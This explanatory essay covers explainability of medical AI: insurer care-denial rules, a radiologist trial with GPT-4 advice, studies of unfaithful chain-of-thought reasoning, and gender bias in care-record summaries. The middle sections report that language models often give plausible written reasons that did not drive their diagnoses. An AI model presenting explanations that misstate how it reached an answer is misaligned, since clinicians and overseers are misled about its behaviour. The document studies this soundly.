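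Article 10, a less well-known provision, comes closest to addressing the fault in the label. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. naviHealth would have had to write down whether a day in a nursing facility represents a day when the patient needed care or a day that somebody paid for. It would have had to give this account to regulators, but not to Lokken.

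### Whether the explanation has to be true

None of these rules requires anyone to prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. The Medicare regulation concerns the patient's condition, so a sound medical reason would satisfy it, whatever the program computed. The FDA asks for the basis of a recommendation but sets no test of whether the stated basis is the real one. The AI Act requires instructions to be correct and explanations to be meaningful, but it doesn't say how a provider should show that a list of contributing factors describes what the system did. A chart like the one for insulin doses, which researchers constrained until it agreed with medical knowledge, might pass as clear and meaningful.

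European data protection law goes somewhat further. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

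If an insurer told Lokken's family that he would have had 12 more days of care if he had lived alone, a regulator could check this by running the program again. But the ruling would help the family only if the decision counted as automated, and UnitedHealth says a physician makes every refusal. Even a successful check would show only that the insurer had described its program correctly, not that the estimate matched the care he needed.

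## Language models that explain their diagnoses in words

Gene Lokken's family wanted reasons in plain language, as did the German care workers who found lists of feature contributions insufficient. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such reasons for any answer. Developers train them first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and then on examples of good answers. A doctor who types in a patient's symptoms can get a diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons that reads like a colleague's note.

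A language model generates both the diagnosis and the reasons for it, whereas a heatmap or a SHAP chart comes from a second method. The reasons may not show how the model reached the diagnosis, though it is easy to assume they do because the same model generated both. They could still help the doctor.

### One model, three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the explanation matters. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, taken from a series of picture puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list.

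Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The other radiologists saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with the most likely first and a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the advice.

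| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no assistance (percentage points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to +11.8 | −4.0 to +9.0 | +5.3 to +19.2 |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
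| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two rows cover advice with correct and with incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, they refer to the first diagnosis.)

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the unassisted radiologists. It also beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked-list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians notice and correct a model's errors.

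### What the reasoning added

The last row of the table does not support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 34 of 120 wrong diagnoses given without reasoning (28%) and 28 of 92 given with step-by-step reasoning (30%), so they rejected wrong advice about as often in both cases.

The radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, even though its second diagnosis was correct in three of the seven cases where its first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. But the groups saw wrong advice about different patients, and some wrong diagnoses are more believable than others. The researchers also counted radiologists as following the advice whenever their diagnosis matched it, including those who would have made the same mistake without it.

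Better advice may explain part of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. About 91% of radiologists followed a correct diagnosis and about 30% adopted a wrong one, so at most about 70% could have been right when the advice was wrong. One more correct diagnosis in 20 would therefore raise a group's accuracy by 1 to 4.6 points.

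Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in all three formats (apparently eight of the 20), the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. The researchers rightly object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, and a real benefit could easily go undetected with so few cases. Still, the experiment gives firmer evidence for GPT-4's step-by-step advice as a whole than for the reasoning in it.

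GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. When a model is more accurate than the doctors using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they think critically about what they read.

GPT-4 is several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues think a ranked list could become more suitable as models improve. They did not measure how much the wrong diagnoses would have harmed patients.

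### Why the written steps may not describe the computation

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. For each one, it passes the question and everything it has written so far through its network. The reasons it writes can therefore influence its answer only if it writes them before the answer.

A language model doesn't have to use the reasoning it writes to reach its answer. If the question resembles many in the training data, the question alone may be enough to determine the answer. The written steps are then text that fits an answer the model would have given anyway. Training rewards reasons that resemble good explanations, and people can judge that resemblance without knowing what the model computed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning shown to the user may also be a summary by a smaller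 model.

To test the reasons, researchers can change one detail in the question and compare the two answers. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in an 84-year-old woman and cites her fever and cough. They change her age to 34, and the diagnosis becomes bronchitis, again because of the fever and cough. Her age decided the diagnosis, but neither explanation mentions it. Four results are possible:

| | Reasons mention the new age | Reasons do not mention it |
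|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changes | The reasons may be faithful | The reasons leave out something that affected the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis stays the same | The model took note of the age but kept its diagnosis | The age affected neither the reasons nor the diagnosis |

Another test edits the model's reasoning but not the question. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a version for models that read medical images. A language model changes one important detail in the written reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe", so that anyone relying only on the reasoning would give a different answer. If the image model keeps its original answer, it was probably not relying on that detail of its reasoning.

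### Edited questions and deleted steps

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice medical questions to run both kinds of test on 14 language models, most of them small, with 7 to 14 billion adjustable numbers. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

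Xu and colleagues changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed the severity of a condition. In 72.9% of these tests, the model's reasoning didn't mention the change and its answer stayed the same. This figure covers 11 models and leaves out three commercial ones whose reasoning was unavailable. The rate was 96% for BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, and 26% for Meditron-7B, another medical model. Meditron's lower rate is not a reason to prefer it, because it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly and often changed its answers.

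The 72.9% belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, where neither the reasons nor the answer respond to an edit. The reasons and the answer still agree with each other in these cases, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the reasons are unfaithful. Keeping the answer was usually defensible too, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still acceptable for 98.5% of them. But the 72.9% does show that a doctor can't assume the written reasons are about the patient as described.

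When Xu and colleagues damaged the written steps and had the models continue from them, accuracy typically stayed the same. The models also did no worse when they answered without writing any steps. These two results are more direct evidence about faithfulness, because they show that the written reasoning contributed little to the answers on these questions. This may not hold for harder cases that a model can't answer from memory.

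*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and the deletions improved answers about as often as they made them worse. This method can underestimate the influence of repeated information, because if two steps mention a stiff neck, deleting either one may not change the answer.

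Sources shown beside an answer raise the same problem. Some systems look up reference texts before they respond. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), one such system, built on Mistral Large, retrieved relevant text for only 48 of 104 questions but still answered 42 of the other 56 correctly. Readers who saw the retrieved text beside one of those 42 answers could easily have assumed the answer was based on it.

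### Right diagnoses with wrong reasons

Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, studied language models that screened patients at an Indian hospital for rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease of the joints. They report that the best model was right about 95% of the time but that medical experts judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

In the full dataset of 160 patients, 85% had the disease, so a program that diagnosed it in everyone would be right 85% of the time. The experts rated the reasoning for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. With access to earlier patients' records, GPT-4o diagnosed all ten correctly, but the experts rated its reasoning correct for only four. Without the records, Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed nine correctly, but its reasoning was rated correct for only one. The gap between correct diagnoses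 and correct reasoning is large, but these are older models and very few patients.

As in the insulin study, the experts judged whether the reasoning was good medicine, not whether it described what the model had done.

A language model's stated reasons are sometimes more accurate than its answer. *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment* (2023) reports that GPT-4 often answered yes and then gave reasons that implied no. Its performance improved significantly when researchers replaced its answers with the ones its reasons implied.

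Researchers also use a model's written reasoning to find out why it made a mistake. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) does this for DeepSeek R1, which reached 93% accuracy on the paper's cases. The paper acknowledges that it is speculative to attribute human kinds of error to a language model from its text.

For simpler models, a mathematical method can detect when a correct diagnosis doesn't depend on the decisive symptom. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) look for a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the diagnosis whatever the other features are. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack if the heart tracing shows a certain abnormality, or if the patient is over 80 and has chest pain. An 84-year-old woman who is having a heart attack has all three features. The model diagnoses her correctly, but her age and chest pain alone guarantee that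 diagnosis, so it would have made the same one if the tracing had been normal.

Unlike a SHAP chart, this result can be proved, but the proof must cover every possible combination of the remaining features. That is feasible for a small model with yes-or-no inputs but not for a language model that reads pages of free text.

### Deference to displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that step-by-step text makes a system appear to think, and therefore seem like something a person could hand a decision to. In their view, this appearance makes deference possible, but whether people actually defer depends on whether they believe the system knows more than they do. They want training in using AI to warn people against asking models for reasons, although they accept that generating the steps can make answers more accurate.

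Their paper is a conceptual argument, and the experiment with radiologists supports it only in part. The radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave its reasoning as when it didn't. But they were specialists who could check the reasoning against the images, and a care worker or a patient's daughter usually has less information to check it against.

An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives didn't influence the model's diagnosis. If GPT-4 writes that a tumour has a bright rim, a radiologist can look for the rim on the scan and reject the diagnosis if there isn't one. The radiologist is then treating the explanation as an argument, whose value depends on whether its facts are true. But the radiologist can't use it to predict how the model will behave with the next patient, and hospital staff could read a hundred sensible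 explanations without discovering that the model relies on age.

A doctor can ask the model which finding would change its diagnosis. The answer is more testable than an explanation of the diagnosis, because the doctor can enter that finding and run the model again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that naming such a finding takes a different ability from explaining the current diagnosis. A model may cite the right facts for pneumonia and still be unable to name a realistic change that would make heart failure more likely.

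Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) show in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* that doctors change their minds after reading a language model's advice. Fifty doctors watched an actor play a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. They answered four questions, saw or asked for advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man in the role and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

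At first, only 12% of the doctors chose the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 recommended this in 2023, but when the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead. Doctors who followed that advice as readily would have made a worse decision.

### The same care record for Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

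Language models also summarise the records that social workers use to decide how much care an older person needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries by changing only the person's sex. He took written assessments of 617 older people in London, whose average age was 82.5, and used Llama 3 to produce a second version of each with the sex reversed. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man".

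Rickman removed cases where the change would not make sense, such as records of a mastectomy, and checked that the two versions matched sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. He counted the words about health in each set.

| Model | Physical health words (women / men) | Mental health words (women / men) | Other differences |
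|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | More direct language about men's disabilities |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | None significant |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | More subjective language about men |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | "Happy" more often used of men |

Only Gemma's differences in health words were statistically significant. It used about 5% more words on physical health for men and 8% more on mental health. These average differences are small, but some pairs of descriptions differed in ways that could matter to a social worker. One man was described as having been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same record was described as having had "subsequent health complications". Gemma described another man as having a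 complex medical history and his female counterpart as living alone in a town house.

A social worker who compared the woman's summary with her record would probably find nothing false in it. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of a model adding a diagnosis that was not in the record. Gemma's summaries of women mostly left things out, as any summary must, so someone would have to compare many pairs to see the pattern.

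The models generate words partly at random, so a single pair of summaries may differ by chance, and the counts are stronger evidence than the examples. Llama 3 had also cleaned up and rewritten the records, which may have made them easier for it to summarise consistently. Each record was at most 500 words long. Rickman did not test whether social workers would have given the women less care.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from this study that choosing a model is a clinical decision. That seems right. The article also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, but in Rickman's counts Gemma used more mental health words for men, and BART was the model that used "emotional" significantly more often for women.

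*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias in these models found it. A good result on one task may not carry over to another, so a council that buys a model for care records would need to test it on care records. Rickman cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

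### Reading the network instead of its text

Rickman's comparison shows that Gemma treats Mr Smith and Mrs Smith differently, but not where in the network the difference arises. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look for the source in its internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the words in a record. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the patient's sex from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it.

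To find out, researchers can replace the numbers the network produces for Mrs Smith with those it produces for Mr Smith, leave the record unchanged and see whether the summary changes. This test is like editing a question, except that the change is made inside the network. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the numbers down into many simpler features, can also reveal patterns nobody thought to look for. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, and a plausible name for a feature can be as misleading as a plausible written explanation.

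Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that did best in the study of care assessments from Berlin and Brandenburg, also uses the network's internal workings. But that network classified assessments and did not write explanations, and the results were for researchers, not for care staff deciding about an applicant.

These methods are a long way from use at the bedside. A doctor with a minute to spare can't examine the features active at every word of a patient's record. Developers could use the methods to find the part of Gemma that responds to a patient's sex, weaken it, and repeat Rickman's comparison to see whether the summaries become more alike. But the methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which are public for Gemma and Llama 3 but not for GPT-4. A hospital that uses GPT-4 can test it only by changing a patient's details and comparing the answers.
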